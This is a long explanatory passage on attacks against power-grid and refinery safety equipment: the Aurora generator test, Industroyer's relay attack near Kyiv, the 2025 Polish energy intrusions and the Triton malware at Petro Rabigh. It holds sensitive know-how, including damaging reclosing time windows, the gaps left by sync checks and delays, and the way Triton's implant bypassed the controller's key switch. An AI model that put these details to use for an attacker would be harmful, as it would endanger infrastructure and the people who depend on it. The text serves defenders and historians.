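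Zeller (2011), in *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability*, describes the video of the test. The machine jolts visibly, and small pieces fly out of the coupling between engine and generator. After more than a dozen hits, white smoke from the coupling fills the room. Zeller cites reports that the torque reached up to five times normal. The generator was damaged, and the engine was beyond repair and was scrapped.

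Instruments on the surrounding grid registered no noticeable effect. This suggests that the machine was small compared with the grid, in which case the torque formula would give a value near the dangerous end of its range. A large generator behind a transformer and a long line might have withstood the same treatment better.

The laboratory made the video for policymakers, but CNN obtained it and broadcast it in September 2007. CNN withheld some details at the department's request. It reported that researchers had changed the generator's "operating cycle", which gave viewers little idea that the attack consisted of opening and closing a breaker.

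More information about the test came out in 2014 because DHS confused it with Operation Aurora, a series of attacks on Google and other companies. According to Waltman's *Aurora*, a member of the public asked DHS for its files on the attacks and received 840 pages about the generator instead. Computerworld's *New docs show DHS was more worried about critical infrastructure flaw* (2014) reports from these papers that the generator lost all generating capability within three minutes. The researchers had paused between hits to assess the damage and follow safety procedures, and DHS officials noted that a real attack could go much faster.

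### Whether the protection was switched on

Engineers still disagree about whether the generator had its normal protection during the test. According to GE Digital Energy, the breaker opened and closed without a synchronism check, on the assumption that attackers had already disabled it. Zeller writes that the relay had this check but that the team turned it off as part of the simulated attack. He lists other protection he would have expected, including a limit on the engine's speed and switches to stop the machine if it vibrated too much.

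Weiss contradicts this on Control Global. He writes that independent consultants set up the protection to industry standards, and that all the protection typical of such a generator was active throughout, including synchronism checks and vibration sensors. POWER magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* also states that the planners disabled no such equipment, but Weiss is one of its four authors, so it does not independently confirm his account. In Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020), he also rejects a claim in *Wired* that 30 lines of code destroyed the machine, saying that the test involved no code.

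The government's papers should carry more weight than either side's account, because officials wrote them at the time and were not selling relays. The passages that Computerworld, Peterson and Waltman quote from them confirm the scale and speed of the damage, and one attributes it to "tremendous over-torque stresses". None of these passages establishes whether the check was on. Weiss himself complains, in Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed*, that the failure to publish the test report has added to the confusion.

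The sources may disagree partly because they are describing different breakers. Zeller says that the check was missing on the tie breaker, which links the site to the grid. A check on the generator's own breaker could have been fully active without stopping the attack, which would fit Weiss's remark that a synchronism-check relay does not protect against Aurora. Even a check on the right breaker can fail to stop an attack. EPRI warns that an electromechanical check may take too long to block closing after the voltages diverge, and a delay of 100 to 200 milliseconds could be enough for an attack. Some checks also supervise only the normal synchronising command and not, for example, a manual switch.

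A fast check that supervised every closing command at the tie breaker would have blocked a dozen reclosings at damaging angles. The damage therefore implies that the check at that breaker was absent, disabled, bypassed or too slow. Weiss's account is plausible only if one of these conditions counted as normal protection in 2007. Whether it did matters less if an intruder has already taken over a relay, since the same access may allow changes to the relay's settings.

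Zeller also thinks the demonstration treated the barriers to an intruder as trivial. An attacker would have to know how the local grid is connected, break into a communications link, and obtain one or two passwords for the relay, which would normally alert the control room when someone gained access to its settings. These barriers make an attack less likely but don't change what it would do to the machine. The people in this dispute have interests in the outcome. Zeller's employer and GE sell relays that they recommend as protection against Aurora, and Weiss supported the utilities that tried out dedicated devices.

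Both sides accept that closing a breaker far out of phase can ruin a machine, because it has happened by accident. Weiss writes that power engineers called it a "million-dollar mistake". An operator's error usually causes a single closing at a random angle, and a synchronism check exists to prevent it. An attacker can choose the angle, repeat the closing and switch off the check.

Weiss also believes that some cases were deliberate. In Control Global's *Aurora is being ignored despite attacks and incidents*, he cites a 2009 coupling failure at the Iranshahr power plant in Iran, which resembled the damage in Idaho. He argues that a manufacturing fault was unlikely to take eight years to appear. But fatigue can take that long, and the resemblance alone does not show that anyone attacked the plant.

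### Stopping the breaker from closing

The cheapest defences act on the breaker. Zeller recommends a synchronism check at every breaker that could separate a generator from the grid, covering all closing commands, whether they come from a manual switch, the control room or the relay's own logic.

An intruder might disable a check that runs inside the main relay, so GE Digital Energy and Zeller suggest putting the check in a second relay with no network connection and a different password. Reprogramming the main relay would then no longer be enough to reclose the breaker. A person inside the substation could still bypass the second relay with a piece of wire, though EPRI notes that they would need to know how the equipment is wired.

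Utilities can also delay reclosing with a simple, inexpensive timer in the closing circuit. In EPRI's 3 Hz/s example, reclosing causes damage only if it happens roughly 0.2 to 0.7 seconds after the breaker opens. A delay of about two seconds prevents this and gives the generator's own protection time to take it offline. If two breakers are connected in parallel, an attacker can open one and close the other, so both need the delay and preferably a synchronism check.

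The main drawback of a delay is operational, because utilities often let breakers reclose automatically after a brief fault, such as one caused by lightning, to restore a line quickly. Zeller advises disabling automatic reclosing on any breaker that could be the generator's link to the grid. EPRI considered a stricter option, a mechanical lockout that someone must reset after every trip, and found that it could also prevent remote closing.

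### Disconnecting the generator first

A power station that doesn't own the substation breaker may have no control over how it recloses. The station can instead try to detect that its generator has been disconnected from the grid and open the generator's own breaker before the substation breaker recloses. EPRI rated several methods for doing this.

| Method | Time to detect | Avoids needless trips | Acts when needed | Cost |
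|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed frequency limit | 100 cycles | Medium | Low | Low |
| Rate of change of frequency | 6–10 cycles | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Rate of change plus estimated angle | 2 cycles | High | Medium | Medium |
| Sudden jump in voltage angle | 1 cycle | Low | High | Low |
| Wide-area phase measurement | 10 cycles | High | High | High |

A relay that measures the rate of change of frequency responds to acceleration, so it can act before the frequency has risen far. GE Digital Energy tested this on a simulated generator. When the breaker opened and closed within 0.25 s, the shaft torque approached or exceeded the machine's limit. The relay detected the acceleration as soon as it reached 1 Hz/s, but the 0.2 s delay used to prevent trips during ordinary load changes left enough time for the attack. A shorter delay would leave less time for an attack but cause more needless trips.

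One dedicated device has no fixed delay. It estimates the angle from the frequency and trips the generator when the angle passes 40°, the largest angle at which closing is still considered tolerable. In the 15 Hz/s example, the generator's breaker then has about 0.09 s to open before the angle reaches 120°. None of the local methods works well when generation matches load in the separated area, because the frequency then barely changes.

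Wide-area phase measurement covers that case by comparing the generator's voltage angle directly with angles elsewhere on the grid. But the measurements have to reach a central computer and a trip command has to come back, which takes time. If the generator's frequency changes at 15 Hz/s, the angle reaches 75° after ten cycles. The utility also has to install the instruments and protect the communication links from the same intruders. EPRI concluded that no method could guarantee the right response every time.

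### What utilities installed

Officials and industry groups reacted quickly at first. *Web Package for FOIA/PA-2013-0102* (2013), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists a June 2007 memo calling the chief nuclear officers of power reactors to a special meeting. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, sent utilities its first notice that summer. In October 2010 it issued a fuller recommendation, which was not binding, but it required nearly 1,900 utilities and plant owners to report their progress every six months.

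The 2007 notice may even have discouraged some utilities from installing the dedicated devices. It called for classifying relays that could close such breakers as critical cyber assets, which brought extra documentation and audits. POWER magazine argues that utilities could avoid this burden by not installing the devices. DHS had planned to have hardware and software fixes in place within two to three years, but Peterson found little sign in the department's papers of progress beyond the early briefings.

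The price of the devices does not explain utilities' reluctance well. POWER magazine put the price at less than a few thousand dollars each. It estimated that a small utility with 20 substations would need 10 to 80 devices and a very large one up to 24,000. At an assumed $3,000 each, the small utility would pay at most $240,000 and the large one at most $72 million, before installation. Utilities also worried about needless trips, and one utility's study suggested that the devices would make the grid less reliable.

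In 2013, POWER magazine reported that only two utilities had a programme to install them, partly to show that this fear was unfounded. Weiss gave the same number in *The Aurora vulnerability is still being shunned by the electric industry* (Control Global, 2019). Eighteen years after the test, he still called Aurora an existential threat.

His count covers only the dedicated devices, so it would miss a utility that added synchronism checks or closing delays to its existing relays. Zeller holds that existing relays with the right settings are often, and perhaps always, enough. Some work on the vulnerability continued, with Southern California Edison asking its customers to check their own equipment and Basler Electric's *Mitigating AURORA Vulnerability with Protective Relaying* (2024) still offering relays to protect against it. Neither example shows how many generators have protection at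 every breaker that could disconnect them.

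## Attacks that disabled protective relays on working grids

An Aurora attack can succeed while every relay works as designed, but intruders on real grids have also tried to disable the relays themselves. In December 2016, after cutting the power at a substation near Kyiv, intruders tried and failed to make its relays unresponsive. In December 2025, intruders at renewable-energy sites in Poland deleted files that some relays needed, and those relays shut down permanently.

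When a relay is disabled, a closed breaker stays closed, so the line or machine keeps running with no visible change until a short circuit or overload occurs that the relay should have cleared. An attacker who wants to cause damage this way therefore needs both a disabled relay and a short circuit or overload. The debate about Kyiv is largely about whether the attackers had planned for both.

### How Industroyer opened the breakers

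Just before midnight one night in 2016, attackers used malware to open every circuit breaker in a transmission station north of Kyiv, according to Greenberg's *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (2019). Part of the city lost power for an hour, according to ESET's *Industroyer* (2017). The outage was smaller than one in 2015, when intruders took over the control software of three Ukrainian power companies and cut off more than 225,000 customers for up to six hours. The 2016 malware issued the switching commands itself, whereas people had issued them in the 2015 attack.

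Cherepanov (2017), in *Win32/Industroyer*, analysed the malware for ESET, a Slovak security company. The security company Dragos checked part of his analysis and published its own in *CRASHOVERRIDE*, which gave the malware its second name. From the two reports, the attack was designed to run as follows:

1. A launcher program waited for a date and time stored in its code. The samples contained two dates, 17 and 20 December 2016, and the outage happened on the first.
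2. The malware stopped the program that normally communicated with the substation's remote terminal units (RTUs) and took its place. An RTU passes commands from the control room to the breakers and sends readings back.
3. It told the RTUs to open the breakers. In one mode it repeated the command endlessly, so any breaker that an operator closed would open again.
4. One or two hours after the launch, depending on the version, a wiper began to destroy files on the infected computers.

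In the third step, the RTUs executed Industroyer's commands as they would have executed an operator's, without the malware exploiting a flaw in the equipment. Industroyer could use four standard industrial control protocols. Cherepanov notes that designers created these protocols decades ago without considering security.

Because the malware held the breakers open, the control room could no longer restore power remotely. Dragos expected a utility in this position to send a crew to the substation to cut the communication link and operate the breakers by hand. It estimated that the outage could last a few hours.

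The malware also attacked the operators' view of the grid. One component overwrote status values on the servers that supply control-room screens, and Dragos concluded that operators might see breakers as closed when they were open. Dragos did not have this component and relied on ESET's description of it. The wiper was meant to stop Windows computers from starting and to overwrite the configuration files of substation equipment, but ESET (2022) later wrote that it often failed.

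Cherepanov thought it very probable that this malware caused the outage, but said investigators had not yet confirmed it. Dragos had high confidence that the malware was responsible, and also linked the attackers to Sandworm, the group Dragos blamed for the 2015 attack.

### The attempt on the relays

A separate tool targeted Siemens SIPROTEC protective relays by sending them a network message that exploited a programming flaw. Cherepanov found that a vulnerable relay would stop responding to any commands until someone restarted it by hand. Dragos believed that the message stopped the whole relay, including its protective functions, and not just its network connection. If so, the same message could also have stopped any backup relay with the same flaw.

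ESET describes the relay attack as the malware's final act, and Dragos confirms that "the attack as implemented failed". The tool had at least two weaknesses. Its makers had hardcoded the relays' network addresses, so a wrong address would have misdirected the message. Siemens had also released a fix for the flaw in July 2015, and a relay with that update would have ignored the attack.

In its 2017 report, Dragos wrote in one passage that it could not validate the tool's existence and in another that it had independent but unconfirmed evidence of it. By 2019, Dragos treated the attempt as an established part of the attack.

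### Whether the attackers wanted to cause damage

*Anatomy of an attack* (2019), a conference paper on the incident, called the attack's direct effects "rather unimpressive" given what the malware could have done. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, argued that year that the blackout was only the first stage of an attack on the substation's protection, and that the attackers wanted the damage to occur when the operators restored power.

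In his scenario, the operators find the breakers open and their computers unusable. They hurriedly send a crew to close the breakers by hand, with little information about the rest of the grid. If the attackers have already disabled the relays, the crew reconnects a line that has no protection. An overload or short circuit that a relay would normally have cleared within a fraction of a second can then continue until equipment burns out. Reconnecting two parts of the grid that have drifted out of step, as in the Aurora test, could also cause harm.

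The order of events is the best evidence for this reading. Disabling a relay after the breakers have opened does not enlarge the blackout, because a dead line needs no protection. Losing the relay's protection matters only once current flows again. The wiper also fits this reading, because operators would normally see in the control room that a relay had stopped communicating, but would be less likely to notice if their computers had been wiped.

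But the same evidence also fits explanations other than an attempt at physical destruction. When Dragos first analysed the malware in 2017, it thought disabling relays might spread the disturbance by causing more substations and lines to separate from the grid. The attackers may also have wanted only to delay the repair, as they did with the wiper, since someone would have to restart every unresponsive relay by hand.

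The relay attack may also have come too late. The outage lasted about an hour, and the wiper was due to start one or two hours after the launch. If the relay attack came last, as ESET says, power may already have been back by the time it ran. Even a working tool would then have missed the reconnection, although it would still have left a live line unprotected. The attackers may have expected the repair to take much longer, as it had in 2015.

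Slowik inferred the attackers' intent from their tools and the order in which they used them. Neowin's *New study hints at the potential motives behind the 2016 blackout* quotes him as saying that these "strongly indicate" the attackers wanted to do more than cause a blackout of a few hours. Dragos itself calls this the "most-likely intention", which seems fair. The relay tool shows that the attackers wanted to stop the protection, but getting from there to burnt-out transformers depends on what they expected the operators to do next, and on a fault occurring before anyone restarted the relays.

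It would also be hard to repeat the relay attack across a whole grid. Utilities use many kinds of relay with different configurations, and Dragos thought the attackers chose SIPROTEC only because the Kyiv substation had it. The technique for opening breakers is easier to reuse at other sites because the protocols are standard. The attackers used it again in 2022 in a new version of the malware, Industroyer2. According to ESET (2022), they scheduled it to cut the power in a Ukrainian region on 8 April, with a wiper set to erase its traces from the same machine ten minutes later.

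### Wind and solar farms in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, attackers damaged equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms. They also attacked a manufacturing company and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. The main source is CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which Poland's computer emergency response team published a month later.

A wind or solar farm feeds power into the grid through a small, usually unstaffed substation. The substation has protective relays and a remote terminal unit (RTU) that links it to the regional grid operator. At every affected farm, a single device served as both the firewall and the entry point for remote maintenance, and it accepted logins from the internet with only a password.

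CERT Polska could not establish exactly how the attackers got in, because the attackers reset these devices at the end and destroyed most of the logs. Some of the devices had previously had flaws that let outsiders run their own code. Companies in the industry also often reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have opened many of the devices. Once inside, the attackers had administrator rights on the firewall, so the segmentation of the internal network no longer kept them out.

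For most of the remaining equipment they needed only the default passwords.

| Equipment | What the attackers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi RTUs | Loaded corrupted firmware (the device's built-in software) | Restarted endlessly |
| Mikronika RTUs | Ran a command to delete all files | Stopped working |
| Hitachi protective relays, in two cases | Deleted essential files | Shut down and could not restart |
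| Converters linking older equipment to the network | Reset them, then changed the password and network address | Became unreachable |
| Some operator computers | Ran a wiper | Lost data |

The relays had a file-transfer service with a built-in account, and the attackers used its default password. CERT Polska points out that installing the relays as the manufacturer recommends would have disabled this account automatically. Some of the RTUs could check that new firmware carried a valid digital signature, but nobody had switched the check on. The check might not have stopped the attackers anyway, because it had a flaw that allowed them to bypass it. Operator computers survived where the password had been changed, because the attackers did not know it and failed to guess it.

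Unlike the attackers in Kyiv, these intruders succeeded in disabling relays, and they needed no special flaw to do it. But there is less reason to think the relays were their main target. At least part of the attack was automated and worked through the devices at each substation in order of network address, so the relays may have been just one more kind of equipment the intruders could reach. CERT Polska describes no attempt to open breakers or to create a fault that the disabled relays should have cleared.

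Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity, as one would expect if the breakers stayed closed when the RTUs and relays failed. Any line or transformer that depended on a failed relay was therefore running with less protection than intended. How dangerous that was depends on what those relays protected and whether others covered the same equipment, which the report does not describe.

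Officials disagreed about how close the country came to a blackout. Two weeks after the attack, Poland's digital affairs minister said that it had narrowly avoided one, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia nearly shut down Poland’s power grid in December cyberattack, minister confirms* (2026). CERT Polska concluded that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation at the farms, but that losing all 30 at once would not have made the grid unstable. CERT Polska's assessment is more persuasive because it rests on an analysis of the lost capacity and on the view of the national transmission operator. However, it covers only the farms, and the attackers had also breached the two heat plants.

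At the larger plant, which heats the homes of almost half a million customers, the attackers had stolen passwords and studied the industrial systems months in advance. When they launched the wiper, the plant's security software detected and stopped it on more than 100 computers.

The attackers' identity is also in dispute. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers the attackers used overlapped with those of Static Tundra, a group The Hacker News (2026) describes as linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. ESET and Dragos had attributed the attack to a different group with moderate confidence. CERT Polska also found some similarities to Sandworm's malware, but too few to decide whether Sandworm was involved.

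### The second heat plant

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also reached a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies 50,000 residents. There they did interrupt generation. They stopped several Siemens controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, and set passwords that prevented staff from restarting the controllers. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

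CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs the intruders' route, which began at one of the wind farms. From the farm's firewall they reached a mobile router, which the farm used to communicate with the grid operator over a private mobile network. The operator had required all communication with the RTU to use a serial link, a simple connection that makes it harder for an intruder to move between networks. The farm complied, but the rule did not cover the router's settings page, which the attackers could reach through a second connection.

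The private network let any connected device contact any other. The attackers scanned it and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password and was connected to the plant's internal network. CERT Polska surveyed other organisations and found that this configuration was common in Poland. It advises blocking traffic between devices on such networks and treating a private network that a plant does not control as no safer than the internet.

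Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant at the time, so the company at first assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the attacks on the farms that day. By then some of the evidence was gone, because the attackers had damaged the controller through which they entered, and the operators had erased the logs on the Siemens controllers when they reset them to get the plant running again. The investigation took more than three months.

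## The 2017 Triton intrusion at a petrochemical plant

In June 2017, intruders at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, accidentally shut down part of the complex while tampering with a safety controller. The people who examined the controller did not look for an attack, so the intruders had two more months inside. A second shutdown on 4 August led investigators to Triton, the first publicly known malware aimed at a safety instrumented system. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant made a similar mistake eight years later, when they first took sabotage for a contractor's error.

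Most of the public record comes from a 2019 investigation by E&E News, an American energy news service, and from an indictment that the US Department of Justice unsealed in March 2022. Julian Gutmanis, who led the first outside investigation at the plant, has also described the incident in talks and interviews. The prosecutors described the target only as a foreign refinery, but E&E News had already identified it as Petro Rabigh. Hart Energy reported that the British government said it was in Saudi Arabia.

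### What the safety controllers guarded

The complex covers 3,000 acres and makes fuels and more than five million tons of petrochemicals a year. The state oil company Saudi Aramco and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical launched it as a joint venture. Its Triconex safety controllers came from the French manufacturer Schneider Electric.

The intruders reached controllers that protected the plant's sulphur recovery and burner management. Refineries remove sulphur from oil as hydrogen sulphide gas, and a sulphur recovery unit turns the gas into pure sulphur. Hydrogen sulphide burns easily, and a high concentration can kill almost at once. A burner management system monitors the flames in a furnace and cuts off the fuel when a flame goes out, so that unburnt fuel doesn't build up and explode. Gutmanis said the worst case was a release of hydrogen sulphide and explosions from high pressure and temperature.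 E&E News drew a comparison with the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people.

As with a disabled relay, the disabled safety controllers could have led to such an accident only if something else had also gone wrong, such as a furnace losing its flame, and the relief valves and other mechanical protection could not handle it.

### From the office network to the controllers

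Prosecutors date the break-in to May 2017. They did not explain how it began, according to Dark Reading's summary of the charges, *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. E&E News blames a badly configured firewall, and Gutmanis found that the intruders had also compromised the remote login system.

The intruders may have arrived much earlier. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, says they broke into the company in 2014, studied the safety system, left, and returned in 2017 with malware made for it. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that they were in the office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. These accounts are compatible if the indictment covers only the last stage.

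A buffer zone separated the office network from the plant's control network, but its firewall was also badly configured. The intruders got through to a historian, a server that stores past plant data, where they read logs from the safety controllers. Around 29 May, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), they used the historian and stolen administrator passwords to log in to an engineering workstation connected to the Triconex controllers. They installed a backdoor and studied how the workstation communicated with the controllers.

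The controllers had one more barrier, a physical key switch that an engineer had to turn to "program" before anyone could load new code. Some switches were already in that position. The podcaster Jack Rhysider, who interviewed several of the investigators, says the walk from the control room to a controller took ten minutes, so staff may have left the key turned to avoid the trip.

### The first shutdown

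The intruders loaded an early version of Triton onto one of these controllers. Within minutes the controller detected a problem and started an emergency shutdown. Idaho National Laboratory dates the shutdown to 2 June, which was a Friday, but Gutmanis and E&E News say it happened on a Saturday.

Accounts of the examination that followed also differ. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Gutmanis says that Schneider collected logs, checked the equipment, studied the data in its laboratory and concluded that the cause was mechanical. Schneider replied that it had nobody on site to review the controllers, and that the plant's staff removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. According to Schneider, disconnecting the power had cleared the processors' memory, so the company could test only whether they still worked.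 It found no fault and sent them back. E&E News supports Gutmanis on one point, reporting that Schneider's specialists ran tests at the plant.

The claim that Schneider diagnosed a mechanical failure rests largely on Gutmanis, who became involved only after the August shutdown. Idaho National Laboratory repeats the claim but cites the same Dark Reading article. Schneider does confirm, however, that its laboratory did not look for an attack and that the customer did not suspect one. In CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), Gutmanis likewise describes the June inquiry as a mechanical and engineering analysis with no cybersecurity work. The plant restarted after about a week.

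The clean test result should have prompted further investigation. A controller that shuts down a refinery and then passes every hardware test may have had a brief electrical fault, but it may also have had a systematic failure that could recur once the same processors were back in place.

### The shutdown of 4 August

According to Gutmanis, the intruders ran their tools several times in June and July. Prosecutors allege that the intruders also installed software on the historian to steal more passwords. They then loaded a new version of Triton, adapted to the plant's model of controller, onto another controller whose key was in the "program" position. Within hours it had spread to others. At 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, six controllers began a safety shutdown after a check comparing their redundant processors failed. The engineers on duty noticed nothing unusual on their screens or in the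 plant.

Some accounts give other dates. Dark Reading's 2019 article gives 7 August, but that was a Monday, and Gutmanis remembers hearing that the attack happened on a Friday night. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* places it in December 2017, when the malware became public.

This shutdown, too, first looked like a mechanical problem to some of those involved. Gutmanis recalls being told that the plant had mechanical trouble and that staff only wanted a security analyst on a phone call to make sure nothing else was wrong. When he asked for details, they said that the emergency shutdown systems had stopped the plant for no known reason and that there had been some odd logins. He wanted to fly out immediately. Schneider describes a quicker reaction, saying that the customer suspected a cyberattack and that one of its engineers responded within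 four hours.

Idaho National Laboratory describes a complete shutdown that lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in revenue, but E&E News reports that only part of the complex stopped. The cost looks far too low in either case, because E&E News puts the company's annual sales at more than $9 billion, or about $1 million an hour.

### The investigation

Gutmanis reached the plant about two weeks after the shutdown with a small team from Aramco, which owned 37.5% of the company. Managers had already decided it was too expensive to keep the plant closed. A financial news outlet had reported on 14 August that the "brief outage" was over, so the plant may have been running with safety controllers that nobody could trust. Team member Naser Aldossary remembers stepping outside and wondering whether he should be breathing the air.

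The team used Schneider's software to compare the program on the controllers with the copy on the engineering workstation, and found differences in the inputs and outputs. They first suspected someone at the plant, since an employee or a visiting contractor could have used the workstation. Then Aldossary noticed a folder called "HP" on the workstation and asked a plant engineer, who said they had no HP printers. The folder contained part of the Python programming language, for no obvious reason. The malware's main program had the same name as Schneider's own tool for reading controller logs.

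The plant's firewalls had recorded successful and failed connections. The team matched these records with the times files appeared on the workstation and traced the activity to someone logging in from outside.

By then the investigators had copied the workstation's disk and memory, which was fortunate because the intruders later deleted their tools from it. When the plant tried to lock the intruders out by changing its passwords and sending login codes to employees' phones, they altered phone numbers in the company's contact lists to intercept the codes. Aramco's team handed the clean-up to the American security firm FireEye and began checking Aramco's own plants, which numbered more than 170.

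Dragos discovered the malware separately in mid-November, according to Midnight Blue. On 14 December 2017, FireEye and Dragos each published an analysis. FireEye identified the victim only as a "critical infrastructure organization".

### Warnings that nobody followed up

The investigators found several signs that staff could have pursued earlier. The company's antivirus software had flagged Mimikatz, a common tool for stealing passwords. Someone had been logging in to engineering workstations from the office network, and computers on the control network were sending out regular signals to the intruders. Rhysider adds, without giving a source, that the controllers' keys were in the wrong position, which raised an alert that operators cleared every day.

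Idaho National Laboratory counted 14 signs of the intrusion that staff had a relatively good chance of noticing in the 90 days before the August shutdown. It compiled the list afterwards from public reports, so the list is better evidence of the traces the intruders left than of what staff could have recognised at the time.

Engineers looked after the safety controllers, while security staff looked after the office computers. Phil Neray of the security firm CyberX argued that nobody had clearly defined which team had to make sure the protection between the two networks worked. An engineer has little reason to suspect stolen passwords when one controller trips, and a security analyst who finds stolen passwords may not know about the trip.

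### What the intruders wanted

The intruders almost certainly did not mean to cause the shutdowns, which exposed them. They had also broken into the plant's normal control system, from which they could have stopped production more easily. According to Tripwire, FireEye inferred that since the intruders went on to the safety controllers anyway, they wanted to be able to do more damage than a shutdown would. Marina Krotofil, who analysed the malware for FireEye, points out that a working safety system would prevent an explosion or toxic release even if an attacker controlled the rest of the plant.

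FireEye concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker "was developing the capability to cause physical damage", as quoted in Israel Defense's *New Malware Caused Operational Disruption to Critical Infrastructure in Mideast*. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while it appeared to run normally. SecurityWeek quotes Lee as calling Triton "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people".

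Nobody has recovered code that would have caused damage. The malware investigators found gave its users access to a controller's memory and then waited for instructions. FireEye considered three things an attacker could have done with this access: shut down the plant, stop the safety system from reacting to a dangerous condition, or do that while using the control system to create the dangerous condition.

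Gutmanis suggested that the plant was a testing ground for attacks elsewhere. E&E News reports that other observers also saw it as a target of convenience where Russian hackers could practise. Improving relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia give this view some support; King Salman visited Moscow two months after the intrusion was discovered. Krotofil thinks the programmers may not have understood the consequences of their work, or may have believed it was only a test.

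The missing payload is weak evidence for either reading. The controllers tripped while the intruders were still trying to establish themselves, so they might not yet have loaded a destructive payload even if they planned to. They also deleted files, some of which may have been lost before anyone copied them.

After June the intruders had good reason to know that their code could trip a refinery, yet they tried again on controllers that protected people from poisonous gas. A cautious tester would have gone back to a controller in a laboratory. Trying again shows at least indifference to the danger, although it does not show that anyone had decided to cause an accident. Prosecutors also allege that the intruders later searched a file server for information on how the refinery had responded to the shutdown. That information would have helped them attack the same plant again or learn from a test.

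Sources told E&E News that the intruders meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment. US intelligence officials have similarly described Russian intrusions into American infrastructure as preparation for a possible crisis. This explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for the effort to control the safety system and the lack of a payload, without assuming that anyone had already ordered an attack.

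### Attribution

Suspicion first fell on Iran, a rival of Saudi Arabia, because investigators found that a hacking group linked to the Iranian government had probed the plant's networks. FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* (2018) stated with high confidence that the intrusion was supported by the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM), a Moscow institute owned by the Russian government. FireEye had linked much of the intruders' activity to an internet address registered to the institute, from which someone had also read public reports about Triton. One of the intruders' tools contained a nickname that led to a person connected with the institute.

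FireEye was less confident about who had developed the malware. It thought the institute probably had the expertise to develop Triton, but said it had no specific evidence that the institute had or had not done so. Later summaries often omit this distinction. Jeffries and colleagues, for example, write that FireEye was highly confident that the institute had developed the malware. Lee argues that private security firms claim high confidence too readily. Dragos tracks the group as Xenotime without attributing it to a country.

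In October 2020 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on TsNIIKhM, saying that it had built the customised tools that enabled the attack, a claim the Treasury did not have to prove at a trial. A grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, in June 2021. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* lists the charges as conspiring to damage an energy facility, attempting to damage one, and conspiring to commit computer fraud. The first two each carry up to 20 years in prison. The department notes that defendants are presumed innocent until proven guilty. Vasquez (2022), in *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz*, reported that the State Department was offering $10 million for information on Gladkikh.

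### Later activity

Prosecutors allege that between February and July 2018, after Triton had become public, Gladkikh and others researched similar refineries in the United States, all owned by one company, and tried unsuccessfully to break into that company's computers.

In April 2019, FireEye announced that it had found the same group using new custom tools inside a second critical infrastructure facility. The finding does not establish that the group had put Triton on another plant's safety controllers. E&E News wrote that year that the group had moved on to manufacturers of industrial equipment, often using widely available hacking tools. SecurityWeek adds that the group pursued sites in other regions with different safety systems. Triton would not have worked at those sites without changes, because its makers had tailored it to the controller model and software version at Petro Rabigh.

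When the indictment became public in March 2022, the FBI warned that the group "continues to conduct activity targeting the global energy sector", as quoted in Packet Storm's *Feds Allege Destructive Russian Hackers Targeted US Oil Refineries*.

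## How Triton reprogrammed the safety controller

The safety controllers at Petro Rabigh accepted new programs over the network without checking who had sent them, as long as a key switch on the controller was set to "program". The intruders therefore needed no software flaw to load their code. They then used a previously unknown flaw to hide an implant in the controllers' built-in software, where it would keep working after someone turned the key back. The most detailed public account is *HatMan* (2019), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) prepared with Schneider's help. HatMan is another name for Triton.

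### The Tricon and its key switch

The intruders attacked the Tricon, a controller in Schneider's Triconex line. If one of its three voting processors produces different outputs from the other two, the Tricon treats it as faulty and takes it out of service, according to Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017). The other two can keep the plant running.

Each processor runs the manufacturer's firmware, which handles network messages and executes the plant engineers' control program once per cycle, usually once a second.

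Two safeguards protect the firmware from a faulty control program. The processor gives control programs fewer privileges than the firmware, so an ordinary program cannot write to the firmware's memory. A consistency check also compares the copy of the firmware running in working memory with the stored original, and stops the processor with a fault if they differ.

The key switch is meant to prevent changes to the control program during normal operation. Midnight Blue describes its four positions.

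| Position | Effect |
|---|---|
| RUN | Runs the program and refuses changes, unless the program itself contains a block that permits them |
| REMOTE | Lets other computers change the program's variables |
| PROGRAM | Lets engineers load a new program |
| STOP | Halts the program and sets most outputs to zero, but the engineering software can override it |

An intruder in another country cannot turn the controller's key switch, but Triton's implant worked with the key in any position. This implies that the switch does not physically disconnect anything the implant needed. The firmware apparently checks the key's position and rejects forbidden commands, and code hidden inside the firmware can skip that check.

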